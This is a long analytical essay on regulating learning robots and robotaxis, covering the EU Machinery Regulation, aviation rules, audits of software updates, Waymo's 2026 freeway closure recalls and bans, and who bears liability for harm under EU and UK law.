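Researchers in the RoboSAPIENS project have complained that the EU's Machinery Directive makes it illegal to use a robot with any learned element in its control system. They consider this too strict and think engineers can sometimes provide the necessary evidence of safety.

The directive, 2006/42/EC, contains no such ban and does not mention machine learning. Under its general requirements for control systems, a hardware or software fault, a logic error or a foreseeable human mistake must not lead to a hazardous situation. This is hard to show for a neural network, and the technical standards engineers use as evidence can be more discouraging than the law. IEC 61508, a basic standard for safety-related electronics, recommends against using AI to correct faults at the three highest of its four safety levels. So the researchers described a real obstacle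 but overstated its legal force.

The Machinery Regulation, (EU) 2023/1230, is due to replace the directive on 20 January 2027. It requires an independent body to take part in the conformity assessment if a safety function relies on machine learning and has "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". When the function is built into a larger machine, this requirement applies only to the learned safety system, and the rest of the machine follows the usual procedure.

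In the laptop-dismantling robot, a neural network that plans how to remove a worn screw does not by itself perform a safety function, provided that a separate, conventional component enforces the 40-newton limit. The manufacturer would need the independent body if it replaced that component, or the scanner that detects people's hands, with one that learned during operation. RoboSAPIENS researchers ruled out a neural network for the step that verifies plans, so their design is easier to reconcile with the new regulation than they suggest in their complaint.

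The regulation also limits the learning itself. The manufacturer must set the limits of the safety functions in its risk assessment. Neither the machine nor its operators may then change settings or rules in a way that could create a hazard, even while the machine is learning. A self-evolving control system must keep the machine within its defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct the machine at all times. For example, a warehouse robot may learn a faster route as long as it does not learn to pass closer to people.

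The regulation does not define "self-evolving", so people can disagree about whether it includes a network that engineers train and then freeze. If it does, a camera that recognises people needs an outside assessment even if it never changes after leaving the factory. If it doesn't, the manufacturer may be able to assess the camera alone, although a frozen network can also fail in unfamiliar light. It is safer to read the regulation as requiring outside assessment for both frozen networks and those that keep learning, because training already makes a network hard to verify, whether or not it keeps learning.

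### Aviation's frozen models

Aviation regulators are more restrictive about learning in operation. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's 2024 guidance on machine learning covers models that developers train and freeze before approval, and leaves learning in operation for later work. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA)'s 2024 roadmap similarly distinguishes "learned" AI, which stays fixed in use, from "learning" AI, which continues to change and which it treats as needing different methods of assurance. Neither document offers a route for approving an aircraft system that learns new behaviour in flight.

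Manufacturers can still improve a frozen model by retraining it on the ground and submitting the new version as a design change. European aviation law already has a process for such changes. The agency can approve a design organisation, which may classify its own changes as minor or major and approve the minor ones itself. The agency remains responsible for major changes. Road regulators are considering a similar process for software updates, but aviation authorities have decades of experience with the companies they supervise, and aircraft usually receive updates much less often than robotaxis do.

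The table compares what each law lets a maker change without another approval or assessment.

| Rule | Change that needs no fresh approval | Date |
|---|---|---|
| UN R156, vehicle software updates | One that does not affect an approved system | In force since January 2021 |
| UN R185, automated driving | Threshold still under negotiation | Expected around 30 January 2027 |
| US medical device law | One that follows the authorised plan | Since December 2022 |
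| EU AI Act, safety components in products | One that the provider planned and documented at the first assessment | 2 August 2028 |
| EU Machinery Regulation | One that the manufacturer planned, or that adds no significant new risk | 20 January 2027 |
| European aviation law | A minor change by an approved design organisation | Already in use |

### Whether a regulator can audit a process

A major advantage of a fixed test is that another laboratory can repeat it. A car either stops from a given speed within 40 metres or it doesn't, whatever the manufacturer's reputation. But a fixed test becomes less useful as conditions change, and companies can design for it. Volkswagen, for example, sold diesel cars with software that recognised an emissions test and reduced pollution only while the test was running. A fixed set of driving scenarios would also encourage companies to design for the test,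 perhaps without any intention to cheat, because engineers naturally tune a system on the tests it has to pass.

Approving a process avoids some of this, but it relies on the company to report its own changes accurately. The Boeing 737 MAX shows how that can fail. The aircraft had software that pushed its nose down in certain conditions. During development, Boeing extended the software to low speeds and let it move the tail much further. The US Transportation Department's inspector general later found that key FAA certification engineers did not know about this change. The software contributed to two crashes that killed 346 people. The FAA had more experienced staff and a better-established system for delegating work to the manufacturer than most road authorities will have when they receive their first safety case for a robotaxi.

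The volume of evidence is another difficulty. *AV Safety and Security Full Report* (2023), by the British vehicle engineering firm HORIBA MIRA, warned that a full safety case may be "impractical to scrutinise". It proposed that the manufacturer send the regulator a shorter report on the vehicle, and the operator send one on its deployment. That is sensible for a small regulator, but it lets each company choose what to include. The regulator should at least be able to ask for any part of the full case without notice.

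Auditing a sample of updates has limits too. Suppose a company releases 100 updates that it has classified as minor, and five of them needed a review. An auditor who picks ten files at random has a 42% chance of including at least one of the five. She would have to read 45 files to raise that chance to 95%, and she would still have to recognise the mistake. If she starts with the updates that changed the car's behaviour most in simulation, she will probably find a misclassified one sooner, but she will then depend on simulation results that the company may have produced.

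Audits can also come to focus on paperwork. In July 2026, one proposal for the UN guidance would have removed an expectation that manufacturers actively develop staff competence through structured training. The replacement text focused on whether the company has training plans and maintains them. Another proposal changed "effective communication channels" to "communication channels". These changes would make audits easier and more consistent, because an auditor can check for a plan in minutes. But a company can have an excellent training plan while its engineers don't understand the system they are updating.

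Some of the weaknesses are in the new rules themselves. In October 2026 the UK listed requirements in R185 with no matching assessment, and assessments with no matching requirement. According to GlobalAutoRegs' summary of the UK's paper, it also found the definition of a "critical occurrence", which helps determine what manufacturers must report, logically inconsistent. Negotiators can fix drafting faults like these fairly easily. A larger concern is that a manufacturer refused in one country might obtain approval from a less demanding authority in another, and other countries that apply R185 would generally have to accept it. The European Commission has proposed more uniform audits of safety management systems and an explicit link between problems found in service and a review of the approval. Both would help, and the second seems essential if monitoring is to affect existing approvals.

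In the United States, no federal authority approves a car before sale. Manufacturers certify that their vehicles meet federal standards, and NHTSA investigates afterwards. Consumer Reports warned that safety cases could become "unreviewed self-attestations" if NHTSA adopted them without independent assessment. NHTSA is currently working on voluntary guidance on the subject, with comments open until 31 July 2027. States can refuse or restrict a service, but few have the staff to examine a neural network.

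Neither method is good enough alone, but regulators can combine them. They could keep a large set of fixed scenarios as a minimum, add to it after every serious incident anywhere, and require the manufacturer to run all of it before each release, which might take a night in simulation. Regulators could also keep some scenarios secret, change them regularly, and run them on updates they select. A manufacturer that failed those tests after classifying an update as minor would temporarily lose the right to classify its own updates. Regulators would still rely on the manufacturer's process for most changes, but they could regularly check whether that reliance was justified.

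## What should happen when adaptation fails?

Even a manufacturer that classifies every update correctly will sometimes release one that doesn't work, or miss a change on the roads that required an update. People then have to detect the failure, limit the immediate harm, keep the service running or restore it, inform those affected, find the cause, and prevent a recurrence, roughly in that order. These steps can conflict. For example, an engineer looking for the cause would want a stopped robotaxi left in place, but an ambulance driver behind it would need it moved.

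### From detection to prevention

A robot can report only the faults it detects. If a robotaxi's software fails to recognise a construction zone, the car may record an uneventful drive through it, and someone else, such as a road worker, a passenger or the police, has to notice the mistake. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) describes a San Francisco couple whose robotaxi sped through a freeway construction zone in May with police in pursuit. An operator therefore needs a telephone number that a road worker can find quickly, and staff who will act on the call even when the car's data look normal.

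When adaptation fails, the car may first need to slow down, stop or move aside. The operator also has to keep other cars from making the same mistake. If a robotaxi reaches a badly marked closure every ten minutes, about six more cars will follow the first one in if staff take an hour to bar the fleet from that road, but none will if they take five minutes. California has arranged one such response in advance. Emergency officials can electronically order a company to clear its cars from an area, or keep them out, within two minutes, according to California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*.

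Operators often have to reduce a service to keep it running. For example, a robotaxi company can stop using freeways and take the same passengers along ordinary streets. The slower trips inconvenience most passengers but don't leave any of them stranded.

Informing people takes preparation. In January 2026 a Waymo robotaxi hit a student in Santa Monica, California, who reported minor injuries. A remote assistance agent in Novi, Michigan, contacted 911. The agent later gave the car directions to the kerb, where it stayed until police arrived, according to the NTSB, the US transport accident investigator. An emergency call from Michigan would normally reach dispatchers in Michigan, so a company has to work out in advance how its staff will reach dispatchers in the right city.

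American recall law does little to inform the people at risk from a robotaxi. It generally requires a manufacturer to notify the owners of defective vehicles, but Waymo owns its whole fleet, so it had no other owners to notify when it recalled cars for entering construction zones. Passengers and road workers had to learn about the defect from the news. Waymo offered three free rides to one rider who had expected to die, according to The Next Web's *Waymo issues its sixth recall after robotaxis drove into highway construction zones*, but free rides, even as an apology, don't explain what happened.

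The company has the best data for finding the cause but also the most to lose from the answer, so an outside investigator helps. The NTSB is investigating the Santa Monica crash, with Waymo and the local police as parties, and intends to issue safety recommendations. To prevent a recurrence, engineers then have to make a change based on the finding and show that it works in situations other than the one that prompted it.

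### Default responses and the trouble with stopping

Often nobody knows the cause of a failure in the first few minutes, so the operator needs a default response like the one for the bus lane. A car that can't tell which lanes are open might slow down and call for help, whether the cause is a dirty lens, a strange arrangement of cones or a faulty update.

The usual response is to stop. Stopping is nearly always right for a delivery robot on a wide pavement, but a car that stops on a freeway may be hit from behind, and its passengers may have no safe way to leave. A passenger who uses a wheelchair may be unable to get out at all if the car stops where there is no dropped kerb.

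Moving aside can also be dangerous. In 2023 a Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco dragged an injured pedestrian while pulling over after a crash. The car in Santa Monica stopped in its lane almost immediately after its collision, and moved to the kerb only later, with a person's guidance. After any contact, a better default than moving aside is to stop immediately and stay still until a person has confirmed that nobody is under or beside the car.

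A stopped car also does harm that grows faster than the time it stands there. Suppose 2,400 vehicles an hour use a two-lane road that can carry 3,600. A robotaxi stops in one lane, and the other can carry only 1,500 an hour, so the queue grows by 900 vehicles an hour. Once the robotaxi has gone, the queue shrinks by 1,200 an hour. If T is the time in hours that the lane is blocked, the longest queue is 900T vehicles, and it takes 0.75T to clear. The total delay is the area of a triangle:

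½ × (T + 0.75T) × 900T = 787.5 × T² vehicle-hours

A car that blocks traffic for 20 minutes delays other drivers by about 88 hours in total, while one that blocks it for 10 minutes delays them by about 22. Halving the time it takes to move the car therefore removes three quarters of the delay, which is a good reason to pay for enough remote staff and recovery crews before launching a service.

### The trial on a fictional parcel service

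In the TIGARS project, Bloomfield and colleagues tried to identify such needs on paper, using their fictional driverless parcel service. They turned the outcomes that IEC 62853 lists for failure response into requirements on the service. Checking the eight original specifications against these requirements led them to add more than twenty specifications.

The list could grow so much because an outcome such as "the service continues as far as possible" is too general to build from. For parcels, it might become a requirement that a package still arrives the same day if the vehicle carrying it breaks down. Besides promising to send another vehicle, the operator then needs to specify how staff will find the broken-down one, who can unlock it, and how the package gets into the replacement when neither vehicle has a driver.

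The researchers recommended starting with the service before assigning requirements to the vehicle, the roadside sensors and the cloud software. They suggested combining STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis) with FRAM (Functional Resonance Analysis Method). In STPA, engineers go through a system's commands and ask when giving, withholding or mistiming each one would be dangerous. For example, restarting the parcel vehicle remotely is harmless unless a customer has her arm in the compartment. Engineers use FRAM to examine how ordinary variations combine. Slightly slow responses from staff, a weak phone signal and a spare vehicle across town are not failures, but together they could make a package of medicine arrive too late.

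A specification can require staff to tell a customer about a delay within five minutes, but it can't ensure that she will use the service again, so goals such as lasting public confidence had to wait for real operation. The trial covered only one of the standard's four process views. It is good evidence that working through the standard exposes gaps in a plan, but because nobody ran a real service, it doesn't show whether the extra specifications would have worked on a street.

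### Waymo's freeway closures in 2026

Freeway lanes often close for construction. In 2026, Waymo tried several times to adapt its robotaxis to these closures, but the cars kept driving into them.

| Date in 2026 | Entries into closed freeway areas | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | Six in Phoenix | Waymo restricts freeway driving until it has better warning of closures |
| 18 May | Seven in the San Francisco Bay Area | Waymo restricts freeway driving again on 19 May and decides on a recall on 8 June |
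| 16 to 29 June | | Waymo updates its cars and begins returning to freeways on 25 June |
| 1 October to 6 November | Eight | Waymo releases another update on 6 November |
| 9 November | Three | California bars Waymo's driverless cars from freeways on 11 November |
| 19 November | | Waymo files a second freeway recall, with no final fix |

A robotaxi recall is a formal notice to the regulator of a defect and its remedy, which can be a software update rather than a garage repair. Waymo's June recall covered 3,871 vehicles. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo stated that its cars in Phoenix had driven past ramp closure signs into construction zones that road authorities had planned in advance, and that its cars in the Bay Area had driven between the cones that marked a closure. Waymo said the software had given too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards "and/or"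 had failed to recognise the construction zone.

That "and/or" matters because the two errors need different repairs. Better recognition won't help a car that detects the cones but rates something else as more dangerous. The form has a separate space for the cause of the defect, but Waymo left it blank.

Waymo's remedy was sensible because it tried to keep cars out of construction zones but also prepared for those that entered one. In an amended report to NHTSA on 2 July, the company said the new software was better at recognising the zones, prioritised them more suitably over other hazards, slowed the car when it might be inside one, and responded better to emergency vehicles there. Waymo also changed its operations so that staff could identify planned closures more reliably and remote assistants could do more for a car that had entered one. The company began returning cars to freeways four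 days before the last of them had the new software, and its report doesn't specify whether Waymo held back the cars that didn't yet have it.

Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports eight more entries into closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November. Wilkins adds that the update of 6 November was meant to reduce the cars' exposure to closed lanes. By these dates, three cars entered a closure after the latest repair. However, Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, dates the last three entries, on Route 101 near Burlingame, to 5 November. The later date is more likely, since it comes from the recall documents and fits the regulator's account in the week after the order.

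Around the same time, a Waymo car tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were deliberately holding back traffic on Interstate 280. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) then restricted Waymo's deployment and driverless-testing permits (MyNewsLA, *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA*, 2026). In KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, a DMV spokesman said the incidents followed earlier restrictions and corrective actions, and called Waymo's driverless freeway operations "an imminent hazard to public safety". The order took effect on 11 November, but the public learned of it only on the 17th.

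Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides in all five areas where it offered them. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) lists these as the Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin. Rides on ordinary streets continued, as did freeway tests with trained specialists behind the wheel.

The second freeway recall, on 19 November, covered 4,488 vehicles with fifth- and sixth-generation driving systems. The June figure included only fifth-generation vehicles capable of driverless freeway driving, so the difference doesn't measure how far the defect had spread. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the autumn entries. On the same day, it filed another recall about police and other officials directing traffic by hand, after a collision in which an officer who had been directing a robotaxi was briefly hidden from it. Waymo had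 finished that repair on 6 November, but according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026), it was still working on a repair for the closed-lane problem and was keeping cars off freeways in the meantime.

### Whether a fix carries over to the next closure

Waymo's cars entered closed areas 13 times in the 38 days from 11 April to 18 May, and 11 times in the 40 days from 1 October to 9 November. These counts alone don't show whether the June remedy worked. The company had restricted freeway driving for part of the spring, and its cars may have met many more closures in the autumn. If they met five times as many, the remedy worked rather well, but if they met about the same number, it achieved almost nothing. An outsider can't calculate a failure rate because Waymo's June reports don't include the number of closures that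 its cars handled correctly.

No repair covered all the closures that came next. In April, Waymo concentrated on getting better warning of closures, but in May its cars drove between cones. In June it improved recognition and priorities, but the cars entered closed lanes again in the autumn. Waymo attributed the November recall to unusual circumstances. Each closure may well have been unusual, but with eleven entries in 40 days, unusual closures seem fairly common when taken together. Waymo's low overall injury rate doesn't contradict this, because it is an average over all driving.

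A company can test whether a repair works more generally before it puts cars back on the road. Engineers could develop the repair using only road closures from Phoenix, then test it on closures from the Bay Area that the software hasn't seen. If the software does much worse there, the repair has probably fixed only the Phoenix closures. They can then swap the cities, or leave all closures marked by cones out of development and use them for the test.

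The entries also came in clusters, so they provide less evidence than the same number of independent entries would. All 13 in the spring happened on three dates, and several cars may have met the same closure on the same day. If seven cars fail at one badly marked closure, engineers learn about only that closure. Likewise, if a thousand cars pass one well-marked closure, engineers learn little about how cars will handle the next one.

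A period without entries can also be misleading. From 1 October to 6 November, entries occurred about once every 4.6 days. If entries were independent, there was a 52% chance of none in the three days after the 6 November update even if it had no effect. Waymo would have needed about 14 days without an entry to be 95% confident that the rate had fallen at all, and longer if entries cluster.

A second example is Waymo's cars, which would stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and then set off again too early. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed in December, Waymo stated that every affected car had received new software. In November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether that update had failed, because most of the violations had happened after it. The timing doesn't prove that the update failed, since the cars had been driving with it for about a year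 and had plenty of time to accumulate violations. But it does suggest that a repair shouldn't be considered finished just because every vehicle has been updated.

### Withdrawal as a form of adaptation

Taking the cars off the freeways worked better than any of the software updates because it kept them out of closed freeway lanes. A company can also withdraw its fleet within hours.

Withdrawal is less reliable when the dangerous condition isn't marked on a map. In another 2026 recall, Waymo reported that on faster roads its cars might slow down but not stop for an impassable flooded lane. According to NHTSA, the company tightened the weather limits on its service and updated its maps as an interim remedy, and every affected car had these changes by 20 April. But the company still has to predict where water will collect, and a blocked drain can flood a road after ordinary rain. Construction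 closures are partly predictable, since staff can look up the planned ones, but police can stop traffic on any freeway without notice.

Withdrawal also has drawbacks. Journeys take longer, and the cars spend more time on streets with cyclists and pedestrians, where they may be more likely to hurt someone. The company also stops collecting evidence about how its cars behave on freeways without a driver. Trips with specialists behind the wheel can supply some of that evidence, but there are far fewer of them. A company that has withdrawn for good reasons will be under commercial pressure to return before it has enough evidence.

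### Agreeing the terms of return beforehand

California's freeway ban will last until Waymo shows that it has taken effective corrective action. According to Potter, the DMV wants proof that the cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards, and has given no timetable. The aim is reasonable, but "reliably" is vague. Waymo and the DMV could have agreed on its meaning before the first driverless car used a freeway. They now have to do so while passengers wait and the company loses money.

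They could have agreed to count closures instead of miles or days. By the 3/n rule, 300 different closures without an entry would show with 95% confidence that the cars enter fewer than one in 100. Showing that they enter fewer than one in 1,000 would require 3,000 closures. The closures would have to be a fair sample, including badly marked ones. The agreement would also have to say how to count cases where the specialist took over before the car reached the cones, since treating them all as successes would greatly understate how often the cars enter closures. Engineers could replay these cases in simulation and count an entry whenever the car would have driven in.

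The return could be gradual. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that Waymo already expands in steps, with closed-course trials followed by phased testing on public roads. After a withdrawal, Waymo could start with a few cars on one freeway, spaced far enough apart for staff to stop the second car if the first enters a closure. Regulators could also ask for a revised safety plan before the return, and there is a precedent for this. When California approved a larger operational design domain for Waymo in November 2025, the company submitted an updated passenger safety plan to another state regulator (Waymo, *Advice Letter 0004*).

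An agreement should also settle when the cars must be withdrawn. Suppose a fleet meets 1,000 closures a month and the agreed target is one entry per 1,000 closures. A fleet that just meets the target will still have two or more entries in some months by chance. The table shows how often different triggers would withdraw that fleet, and one with five times its entry rate, in a given month. Several cars entering the same closure count as one entry.

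| Entries in a month that trigger withdrawal | Fleet that meets the target | Fleet five times worse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 26% | 96% |
| 3 | 8% | 88% |
| 4 | 2% | 73% |

A trigger of three looks like a fair compromise here, though a regulator mainly worried about road workers might prefer two. If Waymo's eight entries up to 6 November were at separate closures, any of the three triggers would have taken its cars off the freeways by that date, before the entries near Burlingame. That comparison is a little unfair because nobody outside the company knows how many closures its cars encountered.

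Fixed numbers have drawbacks. A company can test on easy closures, or dispute whether a car with two wheels past the cones has entered the closure. One entry at speed among workers is also worse than five into an empty lane. A regulator therefore needs to keep the power to order an immediate withdrawal, as California did, and use the agreed numbers mainly to decide whether cars can return. Companies would also benefit from knowing what evidence to collect during the pause.

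The DMV has no authority outside California, so Waymo can decide when to resume in Phoenix, Miami and Austin unless regulators there intervene. Those regulators could at least ask to see whatever evidence California eventually accepts.

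## Who answers for harm when a machine has changed since approval?

Suppose a robotaxi hits a road worker a week after its company released a software fix meant to keep its cars out of closed lanes. She will want to know why the car was there, whether somebody was careless, and who will pay while she can't work. The regulator approved an earlier version of the software, the company's engineers wrote the fix, and a supplier trained the part that recognises cones, so each can blame the others.

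In the TIGARS notes by Bloomfield and colleagues, Takeyama and Kinoshita wanted projects to settle who answers for harm before deployment, because assurance about the future is never perfect. A road worker, for example, can then judge in advance whether the company has the records to explain a failure and the money to provide a remedy. Takeyama and Kinoshita also noted that the OECD and UNESCO treat accountability as a leading principle of AI ethics.

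### Explanation, blame, liability and compensation

People use "responsible" to mean several things. The company *answers for a decision* by explaining why it released the repair and what evidence it had, and a good explanation may show that the decision was reasonable. *Moral blame* requires that a person did something wrong, such as ignoring a failed test. *Legal liability* is a duty that a court can enforce, and it can exist without blame. *Compensation* is the money or care the worker receives, and an insurer may provide it before anyone has established liability.

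The road worker could get some of these without the others. A company may pay generously on condition that nobody discusses what happened. A reckless driver may deserve all the blame but have no money.

*The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) makes a related distinction between a person's assigned role, causal contribution, legal liability and moral responsibility. These can conflict when people supervise machines. A remote operator might be assigned to watch 20 robotaxis, but if one swerves and she has two seconds to react, she has almost no influence over the outcome. It would be unfair to blame her just because her job included preventing crashes.

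In *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, Zoe Porter and colleagues at the University of York start from the sentence "A is responsible for O" and ask who A is, in what sense A is responsible, and for which event. They draw the answers as a network and apply the method to a fictional collision between a crewless ship and a crewed one. In the road worker's case, the supplier might be causally responsible for the missed cones, the company legally liable for her injury, and its safety manager obliged to explain the release. These answers can all be true because each concerns a different sense of responsibility or a different event.

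### Matthias's responsibility gap

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that learning machines can cause harm for which nobody is responsible. His argument runs roughly as follows.

1. It is fair to hold a person responsible for what a machine does only if she has enough control over it, which includes being able to foresee its behaviour.
2. Somebody has this control over an ordinary machine, because the manufacturer decides how it works and the operator decides how to use it.
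3. A learning machine changes the rules it acts on while it is in use, so neither the manufacturer nor the operator can foresee what it will do.
4. The machine cannot take responsibility for itself.
5. Society must therefore give up such machines or accept a "responsibility gap".

*The Start Button Problem* (2025) quotes his description of the gap as a situation in which "nobody has enough control over the machine's actions" to take responsibility for them. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) supports the fourth step for current law, because an AI system is not a legal person.

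The third step applies better to a drone that teaches itself to land in gusty wind than to a robotaxi whose software is frozen between updates, because people choose to release each update. But even those people can't foresee everything a retrained neural network will do.

The first step is more doubtful, because it is unclear how much a person has to foresee. A dog owner can't predict which child her dog will bite, but she knows that dogs bite, and it is fair to blame her if she lets it off the lead in a playground. Similarly, a company that lets 1,000 robots learn on the street can expect some of them to learn something harmful, and people can blame it for failing to set limits. If the company sets sensible limits and tests them well, but a robot still hurts someone, there may be nobody who deserves blame, but somebody can still explain the accident and pay for it.

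One of several replies philosophers have made to Matthias is to assign responsibility by role. The safety manager is responsible for checking each update, and she can do that well or badly even though she can't foresee everything the robot will do. This works only if she has real influence, including the power to stop a release.

Another reply is that people can share responsibility. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* describes a "many hands" problem when several AI agents produce one result together, and the same problem arises when 50 engineers each contribute a little to a robot. Sharing responsibility is reasonable, but if nobody has agreed how to divide it, each engineer may feel only slightly responsible for an injury and leave the others to explain it.

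Somebody can also accept responsibility in advance. In *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare* (cited in *Higher-Order Responsibility*, 2025), Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens proposed that a person of high standing agree to answer for whatever a military robot does, including things she couldn't foresee. This is close to what Takeyama and Kinoshita wanted. It works well for explaining and paying, since people can take on those duties by agreement. It works less well for blame, because volunteering to take the blame for an accident doesn't make a chief executive guilty of it.

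Some scholars would hold the machine itself responsible. *Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI* (2021) cites findings that people attribute some responsibility to AI systems, though less than to humans. But a robotaxi has no money to pay damages and loses nothing when a court rules against it, so holding it responsible would mainly help the company that built it.

*The Start Button Problem* notes the criticism that legal answers to the gap let lawyers agree on who pays without answering the moral question. It concludes that no moral answer has won enough agreement either. This lack of agreement matters to philosophers, and perhaps to a victim who wants someone to feel guilty, but a legislature can still decide who must explain the harm and who must pay for it.

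### Updates and learning under EU law

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), covers products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. The 1985 directive still applies to older ones. Under the new directive, manufacturers are liable even if nobody was careless. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused her damage. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Software counts as a product, and a company that builds robots for its own use counts as a manufacturer.

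A manufacturer can normally defend itself by proving that the defect probably didn't exist when it sold the product. This is fair for products that don't change after sale, but it would excuse many failures of a robot that receives monthly updates. The directive therefore removes this defence if the defect comes from software, including an update, the lack of an update needed for safety, a connected service such as live traffic data, or a substantial modification, as long as the cause is within the manufacturer's control. A manufacturer keeps control of a product for as long as it can send it updates.

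Under the European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), courts must also consider how a product's ability to keep learning affects its safety. According to the preamble, a manufacturer that designs a product capable of developing unexpected behaviour should remain liable if that behaviour causes harm. EU lawmakers decided that a company that chooses to sell an unpredictable machine should pay for the harm it causes, whereas Matthias treats unpredictability as a reason to excuse the manufacturer.

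The maker of a learning robot could still avoid liability by proving that, while the product was under its control, scientific and technical knowledge was not advanced enough for anyone to discover the defect. The test is the best knowledge accessible anywhere, not just what the company knew. Member states can remove this defence for certain products, so the result may depend on the country.

The directive covers death, injury, damage to property that isn't used only for work, and loss of data not used professionally. It doesn't cover purely financial losses, so a bus operator whose bus waits behind a stopped robotaxi would get nothing under it and would need an agreement like the one about the bus lane.

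### An injury after a supplier's update

In 2027 a grocery chain in an EU country buys new delivery robots. A supplier provides the manufacturer with the software that detects people. In October the supplier retrains it, and the manufacturer tests the new version and sends it to every robot. Two days later, a robot runs into a woman who is kneeling to tie her child's shoe, and breaks her wrist. The new version detects people better on average than the old one, but it is worse at recognising people close to the ground. The woman's treatment and lost wages come to €20,000.

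She can claim the whole €20,000 from the manufacturer, which supplied the update, or from the supplier, which made the defective component. The two companies then divide the cost. If the manufacturer pays her and a court finds the supplier three quarters responsible, the manufacturer may be able to recover €15,000 from the supplier. It can't if the supplier is a small business and the companies' contract rules out such claims. The grocery chain isn't liable under the directive just for using the robot. It might be liable under national negligence law if, for example, its staff ignored earlier complaints.

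Hospital records prove the injury, but she cannot examine the software. If she can make her claim plausible, for example with photographs and a witness, the court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence in a form she can understand. She would want the robot's camera recording, a list of its software versions, and any test results for people who were kneeling or sitting.

Engineers could run the recording through both versions of the detector. If the old version detected her in 57 of 60 frames and the new one in only 6, that would be strong evidence that the update made the robot worse in this situation. She doesn't need this comparison to win, because she only has to prove that the robot was defective, not which change caused the defect. The manufacturer needs it more, to recover money from the supplier.

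The court presumes a defect if the manufacturer fails to disclose the evidence, if the robot breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned. If the law requires the robot to keep a log, a missing log counts as breaking a rule. If the technology makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure, the injured person only has to show that a defect, or its link to the injury, is likely. The manufacturer can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

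The manufacturer can't avoid liability by showing that the robot was safe when the chain bought it. Pointing to the better average score is also a weak defence, since the public can reasonably expect a pavement robot to notice a kneeling person. The manufacturer also can't plausibly argue that nobody could have discovered the defect, because a tester could have found it by kneeling in front of the robot.

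Small changes to the story can alter whom she should claim against.

| Change to the story | Effect on her claim |
|---|---|
| The manufacturer supplied a safety update, but the chain didn't install it | The manufacturer may escape liability, so she may have to claim against the chain under national law |
| The chain installed another company's detector without the manufacturer's consent | If this is a substantial modification, the chain may count as a manufacturer |
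| The robot learned the behaviour on the street | The manufacturer remains liable |
| An attacker exploited a security defect | The attacker's part in it doesn't reduce the manufacturer's liability |
| The manufacturer is bankrupt | She can still claim from the supplier |

The directive would not help her if the robot had no defect. For example, if she had tripped and fallen directly in front of it, and it had braked as hard as anyone could expect, she would have to rely on other national law or her own insurance, even with the same broken wrist.

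### The UK's authorised entity

The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* requires each self-driving vehicle in Great Britain to have an authorised self-driving entity, a company that answers for how the vehicle drives. This is often the manufacturer or the software developer. Slaughter and May's *The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 becomes law in the UK* explains that this company takes general responsibility for the vehicle continuing to pass the legal test for self-driving. The regulator therefore knows which company must answer if a supplier's update makes the vehicle unsafe.

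A vehicle that travels without anyone ready to take control must also have a licensed operator. According to Taylor Wessing's *The UK's Automated Vehicles Act*, the operator has general responsibility for problems arising from the journey. A person in the driving seat generally commits no offence through the way the vehicle drives while the system is in control, but can still commit other offences.

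Compensation comes through insurance. Shoosmiths' *Automated Vehicles Act* traces this to a 2018 Act that confirmed the insurer's role in compensating victims. If a vehicle causes a crash while driving itself, the insurer pays the injured person first and can then recover the money from whoever was at fault. The victim has to show that the vehicle caused the accident, but not that its software was defective. The insurer can dispute that with the software supplier later, and it has far more money for engineers and lawyers than the victim does.

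This is better for a pedestrian than having to prove a defect. But the insurance rules cover road vehicles, so someone injured by a factory arm can't use them. The 2024 Act is not yet fully in operation. Carrilho, writing for the website Net Zero Compare in September 2026, says the government's target is 2027.

### Records and investigators

To explain an accident, investigators need to know what the robot sensed, what its software concluded and what it then did. An ordinary event data recorder in a car saves a few seconds of data on speed, braking and steering around a crash. A similar recorder in the delivery robot would show that it didn't brake for the kneeling woman, but not whether it failed to detect her or detected her and expected her to move.

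They also need to know which versions of the software, map and settings were in use, and who approved the last change. The company has to keep every old version runnable, along with the tools it depends on. Under the EU directive, an injured person has three years to start a claim after learning of the damage, the defect and who is liable. The right to compensation normally ends ten years after the product went on sale. A robot updated monthly would go through about 120 versions over those ten years.

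After each serious accident, the company could deposit a copy of these records with an outside body, or at least a digital fingerprint that would reveal later changes. The fingerprint protects trade secrets better, but it can't replace a recording the company has deleted.

The UK Act provides for inspectors to investigate incidents involving self-driving vehicles. Like air accident investigators, they aim to reduce future risk rather than establish blame or liability. Engineers may speak more openly to someone who isn't trying to prosecute them. A victim may still need to go to court for compensation, because an inspector's report doesn't oblige anyone to pay.

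### The Cruise crash

Cruise, a robotaxi company mostly owned by General Motors, had detailed recordings of its crash in San Francisco on 2 October 2023, but it didn't give regulators a full explanation. Cruise (2024) later published a report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, which included a technical analysis by the engineering firm Exponent.

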